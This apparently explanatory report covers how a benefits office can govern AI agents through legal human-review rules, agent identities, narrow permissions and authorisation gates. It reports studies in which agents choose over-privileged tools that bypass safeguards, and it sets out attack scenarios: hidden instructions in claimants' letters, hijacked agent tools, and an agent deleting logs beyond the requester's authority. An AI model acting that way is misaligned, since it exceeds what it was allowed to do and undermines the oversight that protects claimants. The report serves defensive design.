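Under the memorandum, the agency must test a high-impact system before using it, assess its effects and have someone sign to accept the risk. It must also provide human oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases" and, when appropriate, timely human review and a chance to appeal. The memorandum does not define suitable oversight, and it reserves no benefit decision for a person. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations".

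The memorandum does not cover state agencies, including those that run the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps poorer households buy food. A much older rule in the Food and Nutrition Act requires states to use merit-system personnel (public employees hired and promoted on merit) to certify that households qualify. Congress was concerned about patronage and contractors when it wrote the rule, but the rule also keeps the decision away from software.

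USDA (2024), the federal department that funds SNAP, explained how this kind of rule should apply to AI. AI should not directly deny, reduce or end benefits, and a trained caseworker should review and approve each recommended denial rather than merely check that a batch ran. The department wrote this framework in response to an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. It is unclear how much authority the framework still has, but the statute on merit staff does not depend on that order.

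Title 31 of the US Code sets a stricter rule for federal payments. An authorised officer or employee must certify that a payment is correct and lawful before a separate disbursing officer releases it. This makes maker-checker a legal requirement, and software cannot be the certifying officer. If a wrong certificate results in an improper payment, the certifying officer personally owes the government the money. The Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, can excuse an officer who relied on official records and could not have found the error with reasonable diligence. Congress also lets agencies check smaller payments by statistical sampling, and protects officers who certify payments outside the sample in good faith.

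Personal liability gives an officer a strong reason to check a payment before certifying it, because an officer who certifies an improper back payment of £3,000 (or its dollar equivalent) may have to repay it. The officer owes nothing under this rule for wrongly delaying a valid payment, so a cautious officer will let the claimant wait when a case is doubtful. The certifying rules also offer no protection against false debts, because raising a debt involves no payment.

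### An officer who authorises 300 changes a day

Suppose one officer at the benefits office authorises 300 award changes a day. In a seven-and-a-half-hour day with no breaks, she has 90 seconds for each. At five minutes per review, the figure used earlier to estimate the cost of a gate, the same work would take 25 hours. Whether the law treats her or the agent as the decision-maker depends on what counts as meaningful involvement, which can be judged in two main ways.

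One approach is to ask what the reviewer is able to do. Guidelines issued by European data protection authorities in 2018 say that the review must be more than a token gesture, that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and that she should consider all the relevant data. USDA makes the test more practical by adding a suitable workload to the criteria, and says that staff who use AI to advise on benefit calculations should know how to do the calculation without it. The weakness of this approach is that an office can satisfy much of it on paper, for example by sending the officer on a course and giving her an override button that she never has time to use.

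The other way is to look at results, as the CJEU did in SCHUFA. If the outcome almost always follows the machine's output, the decision is automated, whatever powers the person has. This test is harder to fake, but approval rates are a poor guide when the agent is usually right. Suppose the agent makes 300 award changes a day and gets 1% wrong, or three a day on average. A perfect reviewer would refuse three, a reviewer who catches 60% of errors would refuse about two, and one who never looks would refuse none. All of them would approve at least 99% of the changes, so a high approval rate alone doesn't show that a reviewer is failing to check.

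Over a month of 21 working days, the three would be easier to tell apart, with about 63, 38 and no refusals. The office would still need to know how often the agent is wrong and whether the officer refused the right cases. How well people perform such checks is a question for experiments, but in the EU the GDPR requires an organisation to be able to demonstrate that it complies. The office should therefore keep figures on how long reviews take and what the officer changed.

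The better test combines the two by checking whether the officer could find an error and whether she actually changes wrong outcomes. The officer with 90 seconds per case probably fails that test. She has time to compare two fields on a form, but not to work out from a long letter when somebody's son moved out. If the screen shows her only the agent's summary, she has not considered the relevant data at all.

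A court could reasonably accept that she decides all 300 changes if most of them are quick. If 240 come from short forms and take half a minute each, she has five and a half minutes for each of the other 60. The office would have to sort the cases in advance and stop her queue from filling with difficult ones.

If she does fail, the consequences differ widely by jurisdiction. In the EU, the office's decisions would be prohibited unless a national law authorised the automation. In the UK, the decisions would usually remain lawful, but the office would owe claimants the safeguards for automated decisions, which it may have neglected because it thought a person was deciding. USDA's framework tells a state agency to stop using the AI until it has redesigned the work and retrained the staff. Canada's Directive requires a human final decision at the higher levels but sets no minimum time or workload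 for it, though the Canadian guide warns that under pressure employees may start to treat recommendations as decisions.

### Changing an award and raising a debt

The two actions that most need a reviewer in the benefits office do not get the same treatment everywhere.

| Jurisdiction | Changing an award | Raising an overpayment debt |
|---|---|---|
| EU | A person must really decide, unless national law authorises automation with safeguards. | The same rule applies. |
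| UK, central government benefits | Software may decide, and the claimant can ask for a person afterwards. | The same rule applies. |
| Canada, federal benefits | A person must decide at impact Levels III and IV. | The same rule applies, but the debt may score differently. |
| US, state SNAP office | Merit-system staff must decide. | USDA's framework probably requires a person's approval, but the merit-staff statute is less clear. |
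| US, federal benefits | The agency must provide suitable oversight, and an officer must certify any payment. | Oversight is necessary if the debt counts as high-impact, but nobody certifies a payment. |

The position on debts is less certain in the United States because the rules there focus on eligibility and on money paid out. USDA's list of adverse decisions includes cuts and penalties, and an overpayment debt is not quite either. But the list only gives examples, and a demand for £500 from someone on benefits is plainly adverse. If the office recovers the money by reducing her weekly payments, it is also cutting her benefits. An office should treat a debt as at least as serious as a cut, whatever the wording of its local rules.

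The jurisdictions also treat benefit increases differently. USDA's framework restricts only adverse decisions, so it would let an AI system raise an award without a caseworker's approval, although the statute on merit staff may still require that approval. Article 22 of the GDPR does not distinguish between increases and cuts. Both have legal effects, and a claimant may later have to repay a mistaken increase.

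An EU office also cannot avoid Article 22 by moving the calculation from the agent into an old fixed-rule program, since that is automated processing too. The American texts exclude programs that only follow rules written by people, but the agent would still read the letter and supply the date the calculation depends on.

The same reasoning applies to the address updates that the office wanted to leave unrestricted. If entering a new address makes the software recalculate an award, then in law the office has made a decision on the award, even though the agent asked only to change an address and no official knew a decision was due.

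## Giving the agent its own identity and the narrowest permissions

The benefits office has sorted its agent's actions and knows which of them the law reserves for an official, but these limits don't restrain the agent until software enforces them. The office has to give the agent an identity that its systems can recognise, attach permissions to that identity and check every tool call against those permissions.

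### What an over-privileged agent makes possible

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners illustrate the risk of broad permissions with a scenario in which an attacker takes over a minor tool used by a procurement agent. The attacker doesn't need to break into the financial system, because the tool comes with the agent's own permissions, which the organisation made broad to avoid friction. Other agents have also come to rely on the procurement agent's outputs. The procurement agent has become a confused deputy, like Tymshare's compiler. The logs record everything under a trusted agent's name, so the entries look legitimate and the organisation is slow to notice.

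The agent had permission to approve payments and change contracts, so checking each request afresh would not have been enough. The organisation first needed to give the agent narrower permissions for those checks to enforce. It also needed to know which tool or person was behind each request.

### An identity, an owner and a record of authority

The first step is to give the agent its own account. If it uses a caseworker's login instead, which is quicker to arrange, it can do everything she can, and the office cannot tell from the log which of them took an action. If several agents share one account, the office cannot shut down one without stopping the rest.

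The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving each agent its own cryptographic keys or certificates and keeping a register that links each agent to its approved roles. Other systems refuse any agent or key that is missing from the register. Staff also compare the register with the agents that are running, which should reveal any forgotten test agent that still has a working key.

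The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) likewise wants agents to have their own identifiers, credentials and entitlements, tied to their operator's identity. It notes that sectors such as finance need non-repudiation, meaning nobody can credibly deny an action afterwards.

It is less clear how long an identity should last. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft paper for NIST, ask whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last for only one task. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, proposes short-lived identities, because conventional account systems are designed for long-term human users, while an agent may exist briefly and act for many people at once. For the benefits office, a fixed identity with short-lived credentials is probably better, because an investigator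 may want to find everything the agent did in a year, which is harder if it had a new identity for every letter.

Each agent also needs a named human owner. At the benefits office this could be the manager of the team that handles changes of circumstances. She approves the agent's permissions, gets an alert when the software repeatedly blocks the agent's requests, and can switch the agent off. If she leaves, the agent should stop until someone else takes over. Otherwise it could run for years with permissions that nobody remembers approving.

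The office must then record whose authority the agent is using in each task. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners illustrate this with an agent that installs security patches and can write to almost any file. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and tidy up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow this and nothing checks the employee's. Allowing an action only if both the agent and the person it acts for have permission would prevent this.

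In the benefits office, that person is the caseworker who assigned the letter. The claimant's letter is evidence about her circumstances, but it gives the agent no authority to act. If the office bars the caseworker from opening her own relatives' files, an agent working for the caseworker cannot open them either.

### Credentials that expire and checks on every call

A credential is the digital key or token that the agent's software presents with each request. Attackers can steal credentials, especially if the organisation shares them among agents or never changes them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners therefore recommend credentials that expire when the job is complete. If the credential for one letter works for 30 minutes and opens only one case file, a thief gains very little. In September 2026, NIST (2026) also finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens from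 misuse.

An expiry date on a credential does not help if a system checks the credential once and stores the result. In another of the six agencies' scenarios, a customer support agent relies on authorisation decisions stored at start-up. An attacker takes over the agent's scheduling component and uses the stored decisions to reach account-management functions that should have required a new check each time. The attacker then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

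A policy engine prevents this. It is a program outside the model that checks every call against written rules when the agent makes it, then allows the call, refuses it or sends it to a gate. The version described here uses fixed rules, so the same call under the same conditions always gets the same result, however persuasive the letter was. Some organisations use a second language model instead, which has different weaknesses. The office must also close every route around the engine. If the agent's software still has the database password, the agent may be able to skip the check.

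Finally, the agent must have no way to change its own permissions, so it should not be able to edit the policy or the register. It could also gain power indirectly, by creating a second agent with wider permissions or passing a request to an agent that already has them. The six agencies would prohibit unapproved delegation, and they want expiry times and a record of who granted what. The office should add a rule that no agent can pass on a permission it does not hold.

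### The dimensions of a scope

Permission to "change awards" is far too broad for handling one letter. There are six ways the office can narrow the range of actions it allows.

An agent's permissions can be limited by operation, record and field. The operation is what the agent may do, such as read, draft or delete. The record determines whose data it may do this to. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it only needs those of the user who asked. The field is the part of the record the agent may use. An agent that recalculates a benefit award after a claimant's son moves out needs the household details but not the claimant's medical reports.

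The other three dimensions limit how much damage a permitted operation can do. An amount limit caps the size of a payment, a debt or a change. A rate limit caps how often the agent can act, within one task or across all its tasks in a day. A time limit sets when the permission starts and ends.

### OAuth scopes and Rich Authorization Requests

Many systems express permissions through OAuth, a standard that lets one program use another without the user's password. The program obtains a token from an authorisation server and presents it with each call. According to Booth and colleagues, OAuth is also the main way to authorise agents in the Model Context Protocol, a common method of connecting agents to tools.

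An OAuth scope is a short text label, such as `awards.read` or `payments.prepare`, chosen by each organisation. Scopes work well for limiting operations and broad types of data, and the token's expiry time provides a time limit. They are poorly suited to limits specific to one case, because the office would need a new label for every claimant and every amount. For example, a token with the scope `payments.prepare` does not restrict who gets the money or how much.

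An extension called Rich Authorization Requests, which the internet standards body published as RFC 9396 in 2023, adds these details. The program sends a structured list named `authorization_details`, in which each entry has a type and whatever further fields that type requires. The standard's payment example includes the amount, the currency, and the name and account number of the payee. For a back payment of £480, the office could define an entry like this:

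```
{
  "type": "benefit_back_payment",
  "actions": ["prepare"],
  "identifier": "case-4471",
  "amount": {"currency": "GBP", "value": "480.00"},
  "payee": "verified-account-on-file"
}
```

An agent with this token cannot prepare a payment of £4,800 or send a payment to a new account if the payment system enforces the token's details. The standard only provides a way for the token to carry them. Limits on rates and totals also require something, such as the policy engine, to keep count, because two tokens for £480 may each be valid even if the claimant is owed only one payment.

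A separate extension, Token Exchange, lets a token identify both the person whose authority it carries and the program acting for her. The office can use this as a standard way to record that the agent is working for a particular caseworker.

For now, an office that wants to use agents has to assemble these parts itself, but NIST may eventually show organisations how to combine them. Booth and colleagues list several other candidate standards, including SPIFFE, which gives running programs cryptographic identities, and SCIM, which automates creating and removing accounts. They also ask how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict which actions an agent will need. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that their draft attracted more than 600 formal responses. The demonstration project was still only planned in November. NIST has also published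 two blog posts on the subject, *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

### The permission policy for one case

For example, a claimant's adult son has moved out. Her letter arrives on 1 July and gives the date he left as 03/06, meaning 3 June. Her award should fall from £210 to £170 a week. The office has overpaid her by £40 a week for four weeks, so she owes £160.

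The policy for her case starts with who is acting, for whom and for how long.

| Item | Setting |
|---|---|
| Agent | changes-2, with its own key |
| Owner | Helen Marsh, manager of the changes team |
| Acting for | David Orr, the caseworker who assigned the letter |
| Task | Household member has left, case 4471 |
| Valid | 1 July, 10:00 to 10:30, or until the task closes if sooner |

The rest of the policy lists what the agent may do.

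| Operation | Record and fields | Limits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a document | The letter received on 1 July | 5 times | Allow and log |
| Read a case file | Case 4471: household, award, and payments since 1 January | 20 times | Allow and log |
| Draft a letter | Case 4471: drafts folder | 3 drafts | Allow |
| Change an award | Case 4471: weekly amount and start date | Once, by at most £60 a week | Gate |
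| Raise an overpayment debt | Case 4471: amount and period | Once, at most £400, and 50 a day across all cases | Gate |
| Anything else | Any | None | Refuse |

The last row covers bank accounts, back payments, deletions, the policy itself and the claimant's address. The agent may update addresses in other cases, but this claimant has not moved.

The office writes one such policy for each type of change, and software fills in the case number, names and times when a caseworker assigns the letter. The office can set the limits of £60 and £400 from past cases, so that most genuine changes fall within them and unusual ones go to a caseworker.

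### Three requests

At 10:04 the agent calls a tool to read the household section of case 4471. The policy engine confirms that the key belongs to a registered agent and has not expired, and that Orr may open this file. The call matches the second row of permitted operations and is the first of 20 permitted reads. The engine allows the call and logs it.

The letter ends with a request for the office to pay into a different bank account. The request may be genuine, or someone may have altered the letter. The agent calls the tool that changes bank accounts, and the engine refuses because no row permits it. The refusal doesn't depend on whether the request is genuine. The engine returns the reason for the refusal, and the agent can then draft a reply telling the claimant how to change her account through the channel that checks her identity.

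At 10:09 the agent asks to raise a debt of £160. The case and fields match, the amount is below £400, and the agent has raised only 30 debts that day. The rule for debts is "Gate", so the engine holds the request for a reviewer, and no debt exists unless she authorises it. The agent's credential can expire while the request waits, because the gate keeps its own queue.

If the agent had read 03/06 as 6 March, it would have requested a debt of about £670, and the engine would have rejected the request before a reviewer saw it. But the limit does not catch every misread date. Suppose the son had left on 05/06 and the agent read this as 6 May. The debt would then be £320, more than double the correct figure of about £149, but it would still reach the gate because the engine does not check whether a figure within the limit is correct.

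### Splitting the work between agents

This policy still lets one agent read an outsider's letter and prepare a debt. For payments, the office should separate the work further. If one agent reads untrusted documents, prepares a payment and releases it, a sentence hidden in a letter could influence all three steps. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest separating duties among roles such as "Reader", "Orchestrator" and "Actuator".

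Suppose another claimant writes that she lost her job eight weeks ago. Her award should have been £60 a week higher since then, so the office owes her £480. The reading agent opens the letter and fills in a short form with the type of change and the date. It cannot open case files or prepare payments. The preparing agent receives the form and the case file but never sees the letter. It calculates the £480 and proposes the payment. The releasing program, which needs no language model, pays only what a reviewer has authorised, and only into the account already on file.

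A hidden instruction to pay £4,800 into another account might still mislead the reading agent, but the form has no field for an amount or an account. This works only if the fields are strict. If the form had a notes box, the reading agent could copy the attacker's sentence there and so pass it to the preparing agent.

The form does not stop an attacker from supplying a false date, so the reviewer still needs to see the letter. Some honest letters will not fit the form. For example, a claimant may write that her son has left but comes back at weekends. The reading agent needs an option to send such letters to a caseworker.

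The separation also depends on limiting trust between the agents. The six agencies warn that an attacker who takes over one agent can affect any other agent that fully trusts it. The preparing agent should therefore have its own credential, and software should check the form before passing it on.

### An experiment in fitting permissions to tasks

The benefits office handles a few well-known types of change, so writing a policy for each is fairly easy. An organisation with more varied work might want software to predict which permissions each task needs. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tested this on 600 invented requests to the staff of a fictional company with six departments. Each request came with a list of which of 15 permissions it actually needed. Permissions scored from one point for the least dangerous to three for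 the most dangerous, so an agent with all 15 had an exposure of 31 points.

Limiting each agent to its department's permissions removed 27.9% of this exposure. Noyan then trained a small language model on 500 of the requests to predict the permissions each task needed, and tested it on the other 100. Combining the department limits with the model's predictions removed 84.4% of the exposure.

These figures overstate how well a system performs if it grants too little, because removing a useful permission counts as a success. An agent with no permissions would score 100%. In the test, 23% of tasks lost at least one permission they needed. Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system must keep that share below 10% and be precise about what it granted, and no setting met both conditions.

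With permissions fitted to each task, the agent's remaining exposure averaged 4.85 points per task, and only about half a point came from permissions the task did not need. With department limits alone, it was 22.35 points. Most of the benefit therefore came from fitting permissions to the task, and a single "benefits agent" role would lose it.

The permission to read databases accounted for 34% of the remaining unnecessary exposure, weighted by danger. It covered both harmless and sensitive data, so no prediction about it could separate the two. Noyan concludes that splitting such permissions more finely would help more than improving the model. This supports limiting which records and fields an agent can access, as well as which operations it can perform.

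Noyan also tried rules against dangerous combinations, such as reading a database and sending requests to outside websites. They added nothing when the predictions were working. When Noyan removed the predictions and applied the rules to everything a department might need, they blocked 31% of the data team's legitimate tasks. Nearly all the blocked tasks needed only one action from a forbidden pair. Blocking the agent only when it tries to use both would avoid most of this, though the experiment did not test that approach.

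The benefits office has a further reason to be careful with predictions, since the description of a task may come from a claimant's letter. Noyan warns that the model will grant too much if an attacker can influence that description. If software chooses the permissions from the letter, the claimant has some influence over what the agent may do. It is safer for a caseworker to choose the type of change, or for the software to choose from a short list in which no option permits anything drastic without a gate.

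### Agents that choose stronger tools than they need

The policy engine decides what an agent may do, but the agent can still choose a more powerful tool than it needs from those allowed. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in 544 simulated scenarios. Each gave the agent a task and six tools, any of which could complete it. Three were ordinary, and three had wider access or bypassed safeguards. In one scenario, the agent had to record a new manager for an employee. The ordinary tools used the normal personnel procedure, while one of the stronger tools wrote directly to the employee database.

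Six of the 11 models used a stronger tool in more than 30% of scenarios while an ordinary tool they had not tried was still available. The rates ranged from 2.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small model. On government tasks, they ranged from 3.2% to 58.7%.

These rates mostly measure how agents respond to tool failures. The first call to each ordinary tool failed with a temporary error, such as a lost connection. GPT-5.2 chose a stronger tool before any failure in only five scenarios, after one ordinary tool had failed in 13 more, and after two had failed in another 35. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with eight models and also ran three of them without the errors. Qwen3-8B used a stronger tool in 56.6% of scenarios with the errors and 8.1% without them.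 The higher figure is still relevant to a benefits office, where old systems go down for maintenance.

Ordinary safety training did not reliably help. When Yang and colleagues tested a model trained to refuse harmful requests, its score for harmful behaviour had fallen from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its use of unnecessarily powerful tools had risen from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed specifically at this problem worked better, but Qwen3-8B still used such tools in 27% of scenarios.

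Parkinson and colleagues tried two simpler measures, labelling every tool with its level of power and instructing the agent to prefer the least powerful one. For Qwen3.5-397B, a much larger model, the labels alone reduced premature use of a stronger tool from 38.4% of scenarios to 19.1%. The instruction alone reduced it to 9.9%, and both together reduced it to 2.9%. Labels showing only the tools' response times had no such effect.

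The 2.9% figure is misleading, however, because it excludes cases where the agent tried each ordinary tool once and then used a stronger one. The agent never needed the stronger tool in these cases, because every ordinary tool worked on the second attempt. When they are counted, the same model used a stronger tool in 77.2% of scenarios with neither measure and 39.3% with both. Claude Sonnet 4.6 seldom used a stronger tool, but without the extra measures it completed only about a fifth of the tasks. It usually stopped after the errors and reported that it had failed. A benefits office can accept that, because a caseworker can take over the case.

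Newer models may do better, but the office should not rely on an agent to choose the right tool when the office can remove the more powerful one. An agent that can only propose award changes through the normal procedure cannot write to the database directly, however many errors it meets.

### When narrow permissions get in the way

The main objection to narrow permissions is that they stop useful work. If almost a quarter of tasks lack something they need, as in Noyan's experiment, staff will complain, and an administrator may grant the agent everything to end the complaints. Broad grants are already common. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites one vendor's analysis in which cloud accounts used only 1% of their permissions, and a study in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on the code-sharing site GitHub had more permissions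 than they needed.

One proposal gives the agent a small set of baseline permissions and lets it request more, up to a limit set by its owner. Software grants each extra permission for a short period. Holding extra permissions uses up a budget that slowly refills, and wider permissions use more of it. If the budget runs out, the agent returns to its baseline. A separate rule forbids certain combinations of permissions, however much budget remains.

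The cost per minute is

**s × (sum of h × w over the extra permissions held)**

Here w measures how powerful a permission is, for example 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering a system. h starts at 1 and rises when the agent has made many recent requests. s rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination. In the proposal's example, an agent may never combine all three of untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send data out or change something. s is 1.5 when the agent has one of these and 3 when it has two, and the software refuses the third.

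Suppose an agent has read public comments, which count as untrusted input, and needs to repair some public code. Reading the code uses 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units a minute. Permission to write adds a way to change something, so reading and writing together use 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute. In the worked example, an agent that reads first and requests write permission only after finding the fault uses 93 units, compared with 240 if it requests both permissions for 20 minutes at the start.

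The example also includes an attack in which the agent receives a hidden instruction to collect private code and publish it. The agent's use of its budget rises from 3.5 to 49.3 units a minute as it gains access to eight private collections of code, and the budget is too small for a ninth. But the agent keeps access to each of the eight for at least 11 minutes, which is plenty of time to read them. The ceiling, not the budget, prevents it from publishing the code. These figures come from a short simulation with settings chosen to illustrate the idea, so they are not evidence that it works in practice.

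Parkinson and colleagues accept that a disclosure can happen in seconds, and say that irreversible actions should fall under the ceiling or need approval every time. The benefits office should therefore keep payments, debts and award changes out of any such budget, which is better used for permission to read. For example, the son who moved out may have his own claim, and his file may confirm the date. The policy for his mother's case does not let the agent open that file, but the office could let the agent read it for a few minutes without human approval.

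If one agent did all the work, the office could not apply the example's ceiling, because the agent would read letters from outsiders, hold sensitive files and change records. The office would have to split the work between agents that pass information to each other through a strict form, as it should for payments anyway.

The proposal also gives the owner a better way to respond to complaints than granting every permission. The software logs each extra permission an agent borrows, and the owner reviews those it needs repeatedly. If agents often open the son's file when somebody leaves a household, she can add that permission to the policy for that type of change without changing the others. She can also remove permissions that the agent never uses.

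## Building a gate that stops an action until a person authorises it

When the policy engine sends a request to a gate, the office needs somewhere to hold it, a person to decide on it and a separate program to carry it out.

### Propose, authorise, execute

The claimant who lost her job eight weeks ago is due a back payment of £480. To propose the payment, the preparing agent calls a tool that can only add proposals to a queue. The agent has no permission to authorise a proposal, edit it once it is in the queue or release it.

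A reviewer, Amina Khan, opens the proposal under her own login, reads the claimant's letter and the case file, and authorises or refuses the payment. If she authorises it, the releasing program checks her authorisation and pays. The agent can reach no other software that can make back payments, so it cannot make one by itself.

The tool should return a message to the agent that the proposed payment is waiting for a person's authorisation. Otherwise the agent may treat the missing payment as an error and propose it again, or draft a letter telling the claimant that her money is on its way. The office should hold any such letter until the payment has gone out.

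The office's staff decide which actions go to the queue and write that list into the policy engine. The agent may add to the list but never shorten it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want an agent to stop and pass a case to a person when it is uncertain, so an agent that cannot understand a letter should be able to ask for a review that the rules do not require. They also want a person to approve any request to delete logs or audit records before it is carried out.

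### What one authorisation covers

Khan's authorisation should cover one exact action. If it said only "pay this claimant", anyone who got hold of it could fill in the amount.

| Item | Setting |
|---|---|
| Action | Release one back payment |
| Record | Case 5208, version 37 |
| Payee | The verified account on file, ending 6624 |
| Amount | £480.00 |
| Reviewer | Amina Khan, 2 July, 14:12 |
| Expires | 2 July, 18:00 |
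| Uses | One |

Software can enforce this with a hash, a short string that it calculates from the contents of the proposal. Changing £480 to £4,800 produces a different string. Khan's authorisation contains the hash and her digital signature. The releasing program calculates the hash again from the payment it is about to send, and blocks the payment if the result differs from the hash in the authorisation.

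The facts can also change while the proposal stays the same. Suppose the office sends its back payments at 17:00. At 15:30 the claimant rings in distress, and a caseworker pays her the £480 by hand. The proposal still matches its hash, but the case record is now at version 38, so the releasing program stops the payment and returns it for another review. This check would stop too many payments if every corrected phone number also created a new version, so the office can limit it to the fields that the payment depends on, which here are the award, the past payments and the bank account.

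The program that releases payments should mark the authorisation as used before it sends the money. If the connection to the bank then drops, the program cannot determine whether the payment went through, and sending it again might pay the claimant twice. The program should use the payment's reference number to check its status with the bank, and pass the case to a person if the status is still unclear.

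### Precedents from payments

Most of this comes from banking, where the maker-checker rule requires one person to prepare a payment and another to authorise it. The caseworker who assigned the letter should not be the reviewer, because he helped to prepare the payment by choosing the type of change. If Khan decides that the right figure is £420, she should send the corrected proposal to a colleague, because nobody would check her arithmetic if she entered the new amount and authorised it herself.

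The European Union has a similar rule for people who pay online from their own accounts. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), confirming a payment, for example with a phone and a fingerprint, generates a code. The bank must tell the customer the amount and the payee, and it may accept the code only once and only for that amount and payee. Changing either one cancels the code, so a thief who intercepts the code for a £48 purchase cannot use it to send himself £4,800. The bank must also protect what the customer sees on the screen from tampering.

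A benefits office can copy almost all of this, although the drafters did not have its internal approvals in mind. Such a code proves only that the payer agreed to the payment, so a reviewer also has to establish that the office owes the money.

In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) for agents that shop on someone's behalf. It has since donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets login standards. *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, which specifies the current version, requires the agent to have two signed documents called mandates. A checkout mandate shows the merchant what the user agreed to buy, and a payment mandate shows the payment companies whom they may pay and how much. Each contains a hash of the merchant's signed order, so neither works for a different order.

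AP2 treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker, so the user must approve the mandates on a "trusted surface" that does not run on a language model, and ordinary code must do all the checking. A benefits office should design its review screen on the same assumption about its own agent.

AP2 also covers purchases that the agent makes while the user is away. The user first signs an "open" mandate that sets limits, and the agent later signs the final order with its own key. In an example from AP2's *Payment Mandate*, the user lets the agent spend up to $200 at one shop within an hour, and it spends $199. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, a merchant who is unsure what the user wanted can bring the user back to confirm the purchase.

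Anyone who gives permission in advance takes a risk. In the United States, someone who hands her card to another person may have to cover payments she never intended, and the Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) warns that the same may be true when she hands it to an agent. Her bank may be unable to see what she told the agent to do. EMVCo, the body behind the chip-card standards, is working on a way for the companies involved in a card payment to see those instructions, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026).

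AP2's specification instructs shopping agents not to use an open mandate for a second order until they have a receipt showing that the first one failed. Because AP2 treats these agents as potential attackers, an office that borrows from it should have its releasing program enforce the limit instead. The office should also be careful with currency units. AP2's documentation defines one spending limit as a whole number of cents but gives an example of 100.50, which is plainly in dollars. If the office's review screen used pounds and its releasing program used pence, a similar mistake could make a payment a hundred times too large or too small.

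### Choosing a type of gate

One person authorising one action is the standard arrangement, but it does not suit everything the agent does.

| Type | How it works | Suits |
|---|---|---|
| Draft only | The agent writes a draft, and a caseworker acts on it under her own login. | Letters, odd cases and an agent's first weeks |
| One reviewer | One person authorises each action. | Award changes and most debts |
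| Two reviewers | Two people authorise the action separately. | Unusually large payments and debts |
| Plan | One decision covers several linked actions. | A change that affects an award, a debt and a letter |
| Batch | One decision covers many similar actions, after a check on a sample. | The same change to many awards |
| Delay | The action runs after a set period unless someone objects. | Address updates |
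| Claimant's confirmation | The claimant confirms a fact or a request. | Dates, household members and bank accounts |

**Draft only** is the safest option for the office's systems because the agent can change only the draft. For payments, though, the caseworker who acts on the draft becomes the maker, and the office still needs someone else as the checker.

A second reviewer helps only if the two work independently. If each misses 40% of errors and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss 16% of them. But if the second reviewer can see that the first has already authorised the payment, or if both read the same misleading document, the second review may add very little. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest that several agents approve moderate-stakes actions, and that a person also approve high-stakes ones. A second agent does not count as a second reviewer, because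 it may misread a date in the same way as the first.

**Authorising a plan** makes sense when the actions depend on each other. For the claimant whose son moved out, the plan is to lower her award from £210 to £170 a week, raise a debt of £160 and send a letter explaining both. A reviewer who sees all three together can check that the figures are consistent, which is harder if the agent proposes them separately on different days. The plan has to state the exact figures, because a reviewer who authorises "adjust the award as necessary" leaves the decision to the agent.

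The British government's AI Studio has tried out screens for authorising an agent's plan. Downs, in *How might AI agents create space for planning before action?*, describes one that lists what the user is about to share with the government and asks her to swipe to start the plan. Downs wants users to be able to pause or change a plan at any point, because it is "not a contract". That is sensible while the user is still deciding, but any change after she authorises the plan must cancel her authorisation for the remaining steps. The steps should also be ordered so that, if the debt system is down, the software stops before it sends a letter about a debt that does not exist.

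**Authorising a batch** saves the most time. Suppose a housing association sends the office a list of new rents for 200 tenants, and the agent proposes a change to each tenant's award. Software that the agent does not control picks 20 of the changes at random. A reviewer checks those 20 and authorises the batch if they are all right.

If the agent has made two unrelated mistakes among the 200 changes, the sample has only a 19% chance of including at least one of them. If it has misread a column and got 20 awards wrong, the chance is 89%. Sampling is therefore much more likely to catch a repeated error than an isolated one. When the reviewer does find a mistake, the office should hold all 200 changes until it knows the cause. Sampling is also unlikely to satisfy a law that requires a person to decide each case.

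The reviewer must authorise a fixed list, whatever she checks. The European Banking Authority answers questions about the EU payment rule, and its *Dynamic Linking for batch payments* requires the code for a batch to be linked to the account number of every payee, even if there are thousands. Adding, changing or deleting one account cancels the code. But the regulation mentions only the total amount of the batch. Read literally, it would allow someone to move £400 from one payee on the list to another without cancelling the code. The office should therefore include each separate amount in the hash.

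**A delay** lets the action run unless someone stops it, so it is not strictly a gate. It works for address updates, where the office can send a notice to the old address and then hold its other letters for ten days to give the claimant time to object.

For debts, a delay is useful as well as a reviewer. During the delay, the office can write to the claimant with the date it used and the debt it plans to raise, and she may spot a wrong date that Khan missed. The office should not count her silence as agreement, since she may be ill or afraid of official letters.

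**Confirmation by the claimant** means asking her directly. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for the consultancy Public Digital, is mostly about the reverse situation, in which citizens send their own agents to deal with public services. Loosemore recommends that a service ask the person "are you sure?" before it does anything unusual or irreversible, and then send a receipt. The question must go to contact details that the office already held, because a forger will say yes if it goes to the phone number in a forged letter.

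Loosemore also points out that a valid login shows who controls an account but does not prove that a person pressed the button. The claimant's own agent might confirm a change of bank account without her seeing it, so the office should ask for something the agent cannot easily supply, such as a phone call or a visit.

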